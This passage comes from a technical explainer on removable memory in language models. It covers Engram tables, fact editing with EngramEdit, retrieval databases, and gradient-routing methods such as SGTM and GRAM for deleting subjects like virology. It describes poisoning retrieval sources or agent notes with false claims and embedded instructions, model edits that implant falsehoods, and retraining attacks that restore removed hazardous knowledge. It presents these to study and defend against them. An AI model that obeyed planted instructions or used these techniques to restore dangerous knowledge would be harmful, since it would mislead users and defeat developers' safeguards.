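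Several servers can share one copy of the table. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, put a read-only table on a separate memory card and connected two servers to it through CXL, a link that lets a processor read outside memory almost as if it were its own. Each token needs only about 5 kilobytes per lookup layer, but timing is a harder constraint. They estimate that the rows for the second layer of a 32-billion-weight model must arrive within 56 millionths of a second.

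In tests on one chip, the shared card was 1.2% slower than local memory with a small model and 0.4% slower with a larger one. DeepSeek had not released Engram's weights, so Ma and colleagues timed the lookups in other models and did not add the results to the activations. Adding Engram reduced throughput by 7–8% in their set-up, so the reduction can be larger than DeepSeek's 2.8%. A shared table would let an operator correct every server with a single change, but it needs good protection against tampering because an intruder could corrupt every server the same way.

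Engram reached a large released model in September 2026. According to DeepSeek (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its backbone and another 196 billion in Engram tables, split evenly between two layers. It looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens, with eight hashes for each length, which makes 24 tables per layer. Each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers:

24 × 16 million × 256 ≈ 98 billion numbers per layer, or about 196 billion in total

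DeepSeek stores each number in one byte, so the tables take up about 196 gigabytes, not counting some scaling factors. That would fill more than twelve chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each. When the model answers requests, the rows come from host memory instead. DeepSeek kept the gate but dropped the step that blends neighbouring positions, because the gain didn't justify the extra complexity.

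### Switching the whole table off

The table's output enters the backbone at known points, so an operator can set it to zero and leave everything else running. When Cheng and colleagues did this with their research model, it kept only 29–44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided. The lowest figure was for TriviaQA and the highest was for C3, a Chinese reading test.

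This division is much sharper than the one produced by blocking experts in DeepSeek V3. But part of the gap comes from the tests. C3 is multiple-choice, so a model can get some answers right by guessing, which rarely works on TriviaQA.

More importantly, Cheng and colleagues caution that the model never ran without its table during training, so its later layers learned to work with the table's output. Without that output, those layers receive activations unlike any in training, and this disruption, rather than missing facts, may cause some of the wrong answers. The researchers expected the effect to add noise on tests that mix several abilities, so they concentrated on the two extremes, factual knowledge and reading comprehension. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the model would do mathematics or programming without the table, which an operator would also need to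 know.

The version that never had a table scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, and the Engram version scored 50.7% with its table on. Keeping 29% of that score with the table off would leave the Engram version at about 15%. A backbone of this kind can evidently learn many of these facts without a table. The Engram model's backbone either did not learn them or learned them in a form it could not use once the table was off.

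The switch-off test cannot distinguish these explanations, but the brief retraining that Roland and colleagues use to test unlearned models might.

Engineers could also train the model with the table switched off some of the time, so that it learns to run without it. But this would reward the backbone for learning the facts itself, which would make the model's memory less separate from its computation.

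### Changing a single fact

Switching off the table removes almost everything in it at once. Two studies from 2026 examine whether an operator can change one item without changing the rest.

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) uses the table to store what an assistant knows about one person, for example that Maya's cardiologist is Dr Elena Vasquez. Writing a fact changes about 16 rows, the ones the model looks up when it processes the words leading up to the answer. Li compared this with the usual method, training a LoRA adapter on each user's facts, in a model with 1.2 billion weights. Across 20 invented users, the adapters more than tripled the model's prediction error on text unrelated to the user, while changing table rows left the error the same to four decimal places.

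An adapter takes part in every calculation, whereas a row is used only when a phrase leads to it. The comparison may exaggerate the practical difference, because Li also found that adapters did little or no harm to reasoning in stronger models trained to follow instructions.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) takes on the harder task of changing facts the model has already learned. It uses LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion weights, 31.4 billion of them in a similar table without a gate. Suppose the model has learned that Alex works at Lab M, and the operator wants it to answer Lab N. The method first has the model reword a question about Alex's employer in four ways. It then keeps all the weights fixed and searches for a change in the table's output at Alex's name that makes the model answer "Lab N" to all five wordings.

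This output is a combination of several rows, and a row may serve several wordings or several edits. The method therefore calculates all the changes together, by making this quantity as small as possible:

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λ_j ‖u_j‖²

B lists the changes wanted in the table's output, one for each wording. U lists the changes u_j to be made for each word sequence, and A records which wordings use which sequences, with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no. The first term measures how far the result misses its targets, and the second penalises large changes. The penalty λ_j is higher for short or common sequences, because many unrelated sentences use them. This is a least-squares problem with one exact solution, where Λ is a matrix with the penalties on its diagonal:

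U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹ AᵀB

For example, suppose there is only one wording, it uses two sequences, and the output is a single number that should rise by 6. The common sequence "of alex" has a penalty of 1, and the rarer "employer of alex" has a penalty of 0.25. The solution raises the common sequence by 1 and the rarer one by 4, so most of the change goes to the sequence that fewer other sentences use. The total is 5 rather than 6 because closing the gap would increase the penalties by more than it reduced the error.

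Cai and colleagues tested the method on two standard collections of facts, CounterFact and ZsRE. These are the scores before editing and after 2,000 edits:

| | CounterFact, before | CounterFact, after | ZsRE, before | ZsRE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, original wording | 9.5% | 99.5% | 36.9% | 97.3% |
| New fact, unseen paraphrases | 11.2% | 97.0% | 36.5% | 93.7% |
| Unrelated facts | 86.8% | 85.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% |

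The best competing method reached 67.1% on the CounterFact paraphrases. A CounterFact prompt counts as a success if the model scores the new answer above the old one, which is easier than producing the new answer unaided. The small drop on unrelated ZsRE facts also understates the damage. In a separate run, about one in eight predictions that were right before editing were wrong afterwards.

Using the new facts in reasoning was harder. When the model could reason step by step, it correctly answered 37% of questions that required combining two facts and 15% of those that required four, but both figures were well above those of the other methods.

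Cai and colleagues then checked whether the model's new answers came from the edited sequences. After the 2,000 CounterFact edits, the model favoured the new answer on 5,850 of 6,000 test prompts. When they disabled only the changes for the fact being tested, an average of 4.7 sequences, the model stopped favouring the new answer on 5,228 of those prompts (89%). Disabling the same number of other changes affected none of them. This is unusually clear evidence that a specific part of a model is responsible for a specific answer. Disabling a fact's changes also gives the operator a way to undo a bad edit.

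EngramEdit keeps its changes in a separate list and never alters the table the model was trained with, so an edit doesn't delete the old information. With the changes disabled, the model on average went back to preferring the old answer. This is convenient for updating someone's employer, but a poor way to remove private or dangerous information, since anyone who has the files can leave out the list.

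### Rows for phrases, not for facts

The table itself has no entry for "Diana married Prince Charles" that an operator could find and delete. It has rows that the model reads after certain words. The model reads the same rows after "princess of wales" whether the text is about Diana or Catherine, and those rows may help with any question about either woman. It reads different rows after "Lady Diana Spencer" or "Charles's first wife", though the question may concern the same marriage. Blanking the rows for one phrase could therefore damage other facts while leaving this one accessible through other phrases.

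EngramEdit had both problems. About 2% of the unseen paraphrases reached no sequence edited for their fact, and these accounted for half of the paraphrase failures. Without the four extra wordings, success on CounterFact paraphrases fell from 97.0% to 75.0%. Editing also changed the answers to 567 of 17,534 unrelated questions from right to wrong, and about 80% of those 567 had triggered changes made only for other facts. Edits can also conflict with one another. In a longer run of 5,000 edits, 433 facts shared an edited sequence with another fact, and these included 48 of the 49 facts whose edits failed on the original wording.

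Hashing makes deletion even less precise. *TF-Engram* (2026) explains that these designs map many token sequences into a table of fixed size. The January research model has roughly 99,000 normalised tokens, which could form almost a million billion three-token sequences, while each table in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 16 million rows. Most of these sequences never occur in real text, but enough do that blanking a row will usually affect phrases the operator has never considered. EngramEdit avoids this for its own changes by storing them under the exact sequence, but it can't separate what training has already mixed in the original rows.

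For an audit, the table has one advantage over ordinary weights. The operator can calculate which rows any request will read, without running the model, and log them. The operator could later use the log to find every request that read the rows for "princess of wales", along with some that read some of those rows by coincidence.

Working backwards from a row to its meaning is much harder. Many phrases may lead to the same row, and its numbers are useful only together with the matrices the model learned alongside them. For this reason, *TF-Engram* describes the table as part of the model's training and not simply "a static external database". An auditor can't search the table for forbidden statements as they would search a document, so they have to try out phrases and see how the model responds.

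A table with exact entries solves part of this problem. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, May 2026), from a separate group at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, built one from the activations of a trained model. The group took the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens, ran the trained model on them and stored the results in a fixed table of about 12 gigabytes per layer. A new, smaller model then learned to use this table. It averaged 53.9 on nine tests, compared with 52.4 for a model with an ordinary Engram table.

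Each entry belongs to one listed phrase, so an operator could find "princess of wales" and delete only that entry. The model would then use the longest remaining match, perhaps "of wales", or a hashed table like Engram's if there was no match. Each entry still contains activations that nobody can read directly.

### Memory that people can read

The alternative is to store the content as text. The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request and places them in the model's prompt. The operator can read, correct or delete any document and can record which passages the model received for each answer. The model is usually an ordinary one that stores many facts from training in its weights, so it can still answer questions about Diana after the operator deletes every document about her.

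Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to stop specific facts from entering the weights. They used a language model to mark facts, such as Napoleon's birthplace being Ajaccio, in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. Each fact became a database entry with a subject, a relation and a value, and the finished database had 54.6 million entries.

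The researchers also inserted a lookup request into the training text before each marked value. During training, they did not count the model's errors on the value itself, here "Ajaccio", so the model gained nothing directly from memorising it, but it did learn to write the request. When the trained model writes a request, the software pauses it, finds the closest entry and adds its value to the text.

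This made small models more accurate. In biographies generated by a model with 382 million weights, the share of statements that a trusted source supported rose from 14.0% to 31.9%. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, reached 34.0%, although it was trained on the wider web and Zhao and colleagues' models only on Wikipedia. In another comparison, looking up single facts had no clear advantage over ordinary retrieval of whole articles. It did better on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%) but worse at filling in missing facts (58.7% against 75.8%).

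The database also makes forgetting simple, because the operator can delete entries without retraining anything. On a standard test of unlearning, a statistical comparison could not distinguish the edited system from a model that had never seen the deleted facts, and the system's general abilities remained intact. Methods that try to train knowledge away usually do worse, but the test covers facts that were deliberately stored in the database.

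Much other knowledge stays in the weights. Zhao and colleagues intended the model to learn general knowledge there, such as the fact that everyone has a mother and a birthplace. The model can also memorise any specific fact that the marking software missed, because training ignores only the marked values. A sentence that calls Napoleon "the Corsican general" might teach the model his birthplace if the software did not recognise the phrase as a fact. Skills and detailed procedures don't fit into entries of this form, so dangerous knowledge of that kind needs a different kind of module. Because matching is approximate, a request made after a deletion could also match a similar entry about someone else and return a confident wrong answer.

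A company that already maintains a reliable database may prefer to start from it, since somebody may already be responsible for checking the entries. *KARLA* (2026) describes a system that generates training examples from the owner's database and teaches a model to answer from it. Zhao and colleagues instead extract their database from the training text.

AI assistants and agents also keep notes. According to Li, deployed systems most often extract facts about the user automatically, write them in ordinary language in a memory file and put the file in the prompt. Others search a larger collection of notes as needed. Maya's file might say that she is allergic to penicillin and became a vegetarian in 2024. She or the operator can open the file and read or delete these lines, so this is probably the easiest kind of AI memory to inspect. But deleting a line doesn't delete the conversation it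 came from, and the software may extract the same fact again.

Readable notes also take up space in the prompt, and a search can miss the right one. In Li's experiments, storing facts as table rows worked better than retrieval once a collection had more than about 100 facts, even though the retrieval system used a model 2.5 times as large. If this also holds for larger models, developers will have a reason to move personal information from files that users can read into tables that they can't.

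### How false entries get in

Text that people can read can still be wrong, and automatic extraction is one source of error. Zhao and colleagues had to train a separate model to filter out lookups that the surrounding text did not support. A note-taking program could similarly record Maya's daughter's penicillin allergy as Maya's own. Entries can also become false after the software saves them, for example if Maya starts eating meat again.

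People can also plant false entries, often without access to the model. If a retrieval system collects web pages, someone can put a false claim on a page it will collect. If an agent takes notes on incoming email, a sender can try to get a claim into those notes, where it may influence later conversations. The model receives both the web passages and the notes as ordinary text, so a planted entry can also contain an instruction.

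Adding a false fact to a learned table requires more access, but it can work well. CounterFact consists of deliberately false facts, so EngramEdit's score of 99.5% is also its success rate at making a model prefer a falsehood. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend verifying updates, restricting who may make them and auditing their effects.

Problems are easier to detect in text. If each note has a date and a link to its source, a person can compare the note with the source and see what is wrong. With a learned table, the operator can compare the file with a trusted copy and find which rows have changed, but can't tell from the numbers what information those rows now hold. Nobody is going to read all 54.6 million database entries, though, so in practice an operator would check a sample or look up the entries behind an answer that someone has questioned.

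## Training chosen knowledge into a removable module

To be able to remove a whole subject such as virology from a model, rather than single facts, researchers choose some weights before training and control which examples can change them. If this works, deleting those weights leaves a model much like one that was never trained on the subject.

### Leaving the subject out altogether

Researchers usually judge these methods against data filtering, in which developers remove documents on a subject from the training data before training the model. An attacker then has little to recover, because the weights never held the knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues note in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that frontier AI companies increasingly filter their data.

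A filtered model lacks the subject for every user, however. A laboratory that develops vaccines may need the same virology that a developer wants to keep from the general public. With filtering, the developer has to train one model with the virology papers and another without them, and each further group of users needs another full training run and another model to run. With four sensitive subjects, and groups that may need any combination of them, the developer would need 2⁴ = 16 models. Developers can avoid some of the training by training one filtered model and then training copies of it further on different subjects, but they still have to run all the copies.

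Filtering also depends on knowing which documents to remove. Nobody can read the whole training set, so developers rely on keyword lists and small classifiers. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, and it removes over 8% of the training data. A more lenient classifier would remove fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones, and the model would learn from those as it does from any other training data.

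### Deciding which weights may change

In 2024 a group of researchers proposed keeping all the documents and controlling where the model learns them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradient by a mask m that depends on the type of data. Applied directly to a weight, the update becomes

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

When the mask m is 1, the example changes the weight as usual, and when m is 0, the example doesn't change it. Suppose the step size η is 0.1 and a virology passage produces a gradient of 0.5 for each of two weights, one inside the virology module and one outside it. With masks of 1 and 0, the passage lowers the first weight by 0.05 and doesn't change the second. The mask affects only learning, so the model still uses both weights to predict the passage.

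Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million weights and a collection of simple children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. They added neurons to some layers, routed words from the forest stories to them, deleted the neurons after training and repaired the model with a little more training on the other stories. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed more of what the model had learned from them than filtering did, but the model also became worse at ordinary stories. When they labelled all of them, filtering best withstood retraining on 64 forest stories.

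A test on a model with 0.7 billion weights gave less clear results. The researchers routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the error by 1.69 on a set of hazardous biology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Briefly training the model on web text repaired most of this damage. The researchers then tried to restore the biology knowledge from two examples, after which the error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and only 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the result, so the module had captured more of the subject than those words. The difference between biology and web text is real but small, and an operator would be unlikely to accept a module whose removal damages the whole model until it is retrained.

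In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) offer an explanation for such damage. They tested a strict form of routing, in which repeated texts updated only one group of neurons and all other texts updated only the rest. The general neurons could not learn anything useful from the repeated texts, so the model learned more slowly. Deleting the other group then made the model even worse, because the general neurons had trained alongside that group and come to rely on its output.

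Removing neurons can change a model's output on ordinary text even if training on that text never changed those neurons, because the general neurons learn to rely on them. Suppose a score should be 10 on ordinary text and the removable neurons add 2. The general neurons learn to supply the other 8, so the score falls to 8 when the removable neurons are gone. DeepSeek's Engram model has the same problem when an operator switches off its table.

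### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM, which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, tackles this dependence by switching the removable weights off for part of the ordinary data. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, the researchers set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. Training then treats three kinds of data differently:

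| Data | Removable weights during prediction | Updates removable weights? | Updates the other weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove (forget data) | On | Yes | No |
| Labelled as something else (retain data) | Off | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled | On | Yes | Yes |

SGTM also masks gradients differently. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients as they passed back through the network, which disturbed the updates to weights elsewhere. SGTM calculates every gradient normally, then discards the unwanted ones.

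The main experiment used a model with 254 million weights and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology made up 3.7%. An automatic classifier gave each article a single topic, so an article about a drug might be labelled "medicine" even if it contained a lot of biology. The researchers treated all the biology articles as forget data, a tenth of the others as retain data and the rest as unlabelled. They compared the result with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

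To make the errors easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues worked out how much of an ordinary model's training would have produced the same error:

| | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, after deletion | 1% | 62% | about 94% |
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it learned general subjects about 6% more slowly. The filtered models gained on general subjects because they spent the same amount of training on fewer subjects.

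The researchers then restored each model's biology knowledge by training it on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject, was undone after 13 million biology tokens. The SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would need about two thirds of that amount to undo SGTM.

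Part of this resistance may come from the SGTM model being slightly worse in general, since worse models also relear more slowly. When the researchers compared it with filtered models of similar general quality, whose training they had stopped early, it resisted relearning for about as long as the model trained with the weak filter. Its biology error also fell faster than that model's at the start, so some of the knowledge was probably still easy to recover.

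For a vaccine laboratory, the more serious problem is that even before the deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15% of its training. Labelled biology articles could update only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, which were too few to learn the subject well. A looser version, with a larger module and some shared weights that biology articles could also update, reached 70% before deletion and fell to 12% afterward. The strict form of SGTM is good for removing knowledge, but a developer who wants to offer that knowledge to some users needs the model to perform well on the subject while the module is in place.

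### Several modules in one model

Roland and colleagues at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose and published the method in July 2026. Every MLP block keeps a large core and gains one small extra MLP for each sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged block is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the block, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. Suppose that for one number in the list the core contributes 5, the virology module adds 2 and the nuclear physics module subtracts 1. The output is 5 with both modules off, 7 with only virology on and 6 with both on. A mixture of experts uses a router to choose its modules, but here the active modules are set by the data's labels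 during training and by the operator afterwards.

Three settings control the training. The *auxiliary factor* sets how often passages on a sensitive subject, such as virology, appear relative to their share of the data, so a value of 3 makes them appear three times as often. Each of these passages always updates the module for its subject, and the *auxiliary spread* is the probability that it also updates the core. At 0 the core learns nothing directly from virology papers, and at 1 it learns from all of them. *Core robustness* is the probability that a randomly chosen module is also switched on while the model trains on general text, which teaches the core to work with or without a module.

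The spread setting relaxes SGTM's rule that labelled forget data never change the other weights. Roland and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their larger experiments, so about half of the virology batches also changed the core. They accepted some leakage so that the model would be good at virology when the module is on.

### Measuring what is missing

A language model's error is hard to interpret on its own, because improvements late in training take far more work than early ones. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each error into a compute ratio, much as Shilov and colleagues did with their percentages. They first record the error of an ordinary model, trained on all the data, at about 100 points during its training. A smooth curve L(s) through these points gives the error after s steps, and reading it backwards, written L⁻¹, gives the number of steps that corresponds to an error. The compute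 ratio is

CR = L⁻¹(error of the tested model) ÷ L⁻¹(final error of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its error on virology is 2.4 after 5,000 steps and 2.2 at the end. If a GRAM model with its virology module turned off has an error of 2.4, its compute ratio is 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5. A model with an error below 2.2 would have a ratio above 1.

Much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English sentences and the conventions of scientific writing, which a model can learn from other text. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half of the virology knowledge is left. Even a model trained without any virology papers scores well above 0, so that model's score is the target.

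### From children's stories to virology

The smallest test used 2 million artificial children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million weights. Four topics got their own modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, with LoRA adapters added to a filtered model, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the forget data as uncertain as possible. These are the average compute ratios:

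| | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within about 0.02 of filtering on every measure, using one training run instead of five. Retraining undid almost all of MaxEnt's removal. The stories also show the effect of turning a module off. Given a prompt in which a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside, the model wrote about a small, glowing alien with the alien module on, and about tiny robots working in the fields with it off.

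Children's stories share most of their vocabulary and plots whatever the topic, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.77 may look modest, but filtering did no better.

In these small models, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the score on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, so most of the gap between the two scores disappeared. With core robustness at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off and 0.87 with one on. Intermediate values brought both scores to about 0.93. At 1, the core never trained on its own, and its score without modules dropped to 0.79. Ghosal and colleagues had warned of this kind of dependence on modules, and GRAM avoids it only if core robustness is set well.

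The researchers also increased the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20 while keeping total training the same. Scores on general and kept topics stayed at about 0.9. Scores on removed topics rose a little with the number of modules but stayed between 0.65 and 0.74.

In a second experiment, closer to the intended use, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, a little-used programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers prepared the same way as the sensitive ones, so that the modules could not score well just by learning what a paper looks like. Each module had 49 million weights.

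GRAM again performed similarly to filtering on general text and on both the kept and removed subjects, with a fifth of the training. With the module on, the model scored about 0.98 on virology. GRAM's removal again withstood brief retraining much better than MaxEnt's, but the retraining used only about 1.3% of the original data on each subject. The researchers expect retraining on more data to restore some of the knowledge even in a filtered model.

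They also looked at single words in a few sentences chosen as illustrations. In one about a dormant herpes virus, switching off the virology module raised the error on terms such as "latency" and "viral" but barely changed it on the connecting words. An operator can also turn a module down partway by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number rose, the score on the module's subject climbed steadily while the score on general text stayed level.

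One training run with four modules yields 16 configurations, and an operator would have to test each one before relying on it. At most one module was active at a time during training, so the modules weren't guaranteed to work together. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four, the model did as well on virology as it had with the virology module alone.

### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, to see whether the method still works as models grow. They increased the training data with model size and kept the sensitive subjects at 1% of the general data. At every size they tested one configuration, with virology on and the other three subjects off.

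GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every model size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell and retraining recovered less. The researchers suspect that a small model improves on nuclear physics mostly by getting better at English, which it can learn just as well from general text. They think more of a larger model's improvement comes from learning the physics itself, which a model trained without the physics papers would miss.

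Two details make this result less encouraging. The compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and Roland and colleagues point out that bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large model that scores 0.5 on cybersecurity could be better at it than a small one that scores 0.7, and a developer worried about misuse cares about absolute ability. The retraining attack also stayed the same size while the training data grew about a hundredfold, so it was much weaker, relative to the original training, against the largest models.

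The results at 2 and 5 billion weights are the least certain because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at those sizes. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on virology was higher than the trend predicted because the researchers had corrected a flaw in the training procedure but kept a setting chosen to compensate for it. The flaw involved adding up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights, which engineers often do to save memory. If some of those batches contain general text and others virology, gradients from the general text can leak into the virology module and dilute what it learns. In a separate test at 200 million weights, the correction raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the score on removed subjects at about 0.7.

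### When half the labels are missing

All of these results assume that every passage has the right label. Roland and colleagues dropped this assumption by hiding the labels on half of the training data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. For GRAM, the researchers switched on the core and all the modules for unlabelled passages and let them all learn. They also had to shrink the modules from 10% of the width of an ordinary MLP block to 1.25%.

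With every module off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. GRAM removed far more of the sensitive knowledge than filtering, which is the standard the other methods are meant to match.

The likely reason is absorption, Cloud and colleagues' term for a module's tendency to learn unlabelled examples similar to those it already specialises in. In their account, labelled examples first build up useful features in the module, and those features then help to predict similar unlabelled passages. Because the predictions are already good, little error remains for training the rest of the network.

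Suppose the right answer to a virology question is 10, and the model's answer is the sum of a number c from the core and a number v from the virology module. Training on labelled papers has already raised v to 8, while c is still 0. Training on an unlabelled paper then updates both. The remaining error is 2, and since c and v affect the answer equally, each rises by 1. Deleting the module leaves c = 1. If v had also started at 0, each would have risen to 5. If the training data were filtered instead of using a module, and the filter missed this paper, the core would learn the whole 10.

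Absorption also seems to extend to related material. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the list of numbers that passes between layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much of the targeted knowledge a model learns outside the removable module. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, left a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then tried to remove the Spanish by deleting the removable weights. Afterwards, the model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is 965,000 divided by 144 million, or 0.7%. For a filter that missed the same stories, leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage in the 64-million-weight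 model stayed below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million weights.

They also checked which weights the data would change without masks. Spanish stories produced much larger relative changes in the removable weights than in the others, as expected if absorption occurs. Roland and colleagues have not yet tested whether the same mechanism explains GRAM's result.

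Spanish is easy to tell from English, though, and in both experiments the missing labels were a random sample. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as one that describes a dangerous method in innocent terms. If the module has never learned from anything similar, it will be poorly equipped to absorb such a document. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind among their questions for future study, and these errors may matter more to a developer than the other questions.

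### When an adapter would do

LoRA adapters matched GRAM in several of these tests, and engineers already know how to use them. Roland and colleagues first trained a model on the general data alone, then froze its weights and trained one adapter for each sensitive subject. Each adapter had as many weights as a GRAM module. With the adapters off, the model has had no training on those subjects.

The two methods gave similar results at 800 million weights and across the range of sizes. The shape of the module also made little difference when, at 100 million weights, the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and replaced the ordinary adapters with small MLPs. The methods differ in when the model learns the sensitive subjects, which is throughout training with GRAM and after training with adapters.

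GRAM did better than the LoRA adapters when the operator switched on several modules at once. Adding all four adapters made the model worse on every subject, and the researchers do not know why GRAM's modules combine more reliably. GRAM also did much better when half the labels were missing, because the model underneath the adapters had already learned from the unlabelled sensitive papers. The conditions may otherwise have favoured LoRA, because there was little sensitive data and the model went through it only once. Adapters can run out of capacity when they have more to learn.

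A developer who has reliable labels, and whose users each need one extra subject, could therefore probably use adapters without changing how the main model is trained. The main reason to use GRAM instead is unreliable labels, which developers of large models usually have.

### A switch for every document

Some removal requests concern a single text, such as an article a newspaper wants taken out or a web page containing a person's details. Training a separate module for each document would be impractical with millions of documents, and each module would have very little text to learn from.

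*Memorization Sinks* instead proposes assigning each document neurons from a common pool. Some neurons in each MLP block are always active. The rest form the pool of "sinks", and each document activates the same subset of them every time it appears in training. Nothing blocks the gradients, so a document updates the always-active neurons as well as its sinks.

Memorised text ends up mainly in the sinks because training on other documents interferes with it less there. The shared neurons may start to store a sentence from one article, but training on thousands of other articles then overwrites it. The article's sinks are off for most of those other articles, so the sentence remains stored in them. Once the sinks can reproduce the sentence, the shared neurons have little error left to learn from. Training repeatedly reinforces patterns common to many documents, such as grammar, so these stay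 in the shared neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, using training data that repeated certain stories many times. An ordinary model predicts such stories far better than new ones, because it has memorised them. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models do. Much of the memorised text evidently remained in the shared neurons. The method also needed to recognise repeated copies of a document. In smaller tests, it still worked when it made mistakes in recognising copies in 10% of cases, but it worked much less well at 50%.

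In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (June 2026), the same researchers, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, turned the idea into a tool for removing sources. They call models built this way NULLs, and trained one with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP block had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. A random number generator used each article's title to pick 100 sinks for that article, so two articles share 100 × 100 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average.

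To test whether the model remembered a fact, the researchers compared the probability it gave to the right answer with the average for several plausible wrong ones. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as quickly as the unique ones.

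In another test, Ghosal and colleagues assigned the seven Harry Potter books a shared set of sinks in a model otherwise trained on web pages. With those sinks turned off, the model continued the first book's opening line with a report of a city council meeting. It also relearned the books no faster than a model that had never seen them, whereas ten steps of training reversed the effect of an unlearning method. On four standard tests, the NULLs model averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model averaged 55.5%, a difference well within the margin of error.

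Switching off an article's sinks does not delete them, so anyone with the weights and the article's title could generate the same selection and switch them back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that an operator can permanently set the sinks to zero. But each article uses one eightieth of the pool, which works out to about 75,000 articles per sink. Permanently deleting one article does little harm to the others, but after 80 such deletions about 63% of the pool would be gone, along with much of what the remaining articles had stored there.

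NULLs are also poorly suited to removing a dangerous subject if every document has its own sinks. A technique described in hundreds of papers is shared knowledge, which tends to collect in the neurons that are always on. The developer would have to define the whole subject as one source before training, as the researchers did with Harry Potter, and even then training on that source could update the shared neurons. GRAM's spread setting can limit those updates, which Roland and colleagues consider a potentially important difference. Neither method can selectively remove knowledge that doesn't match the groups its developer chose. For example, if all of virology shares a module, a developer can't use that module to remove only the knowledge of a single virus.

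### Overlapping subjects and later training

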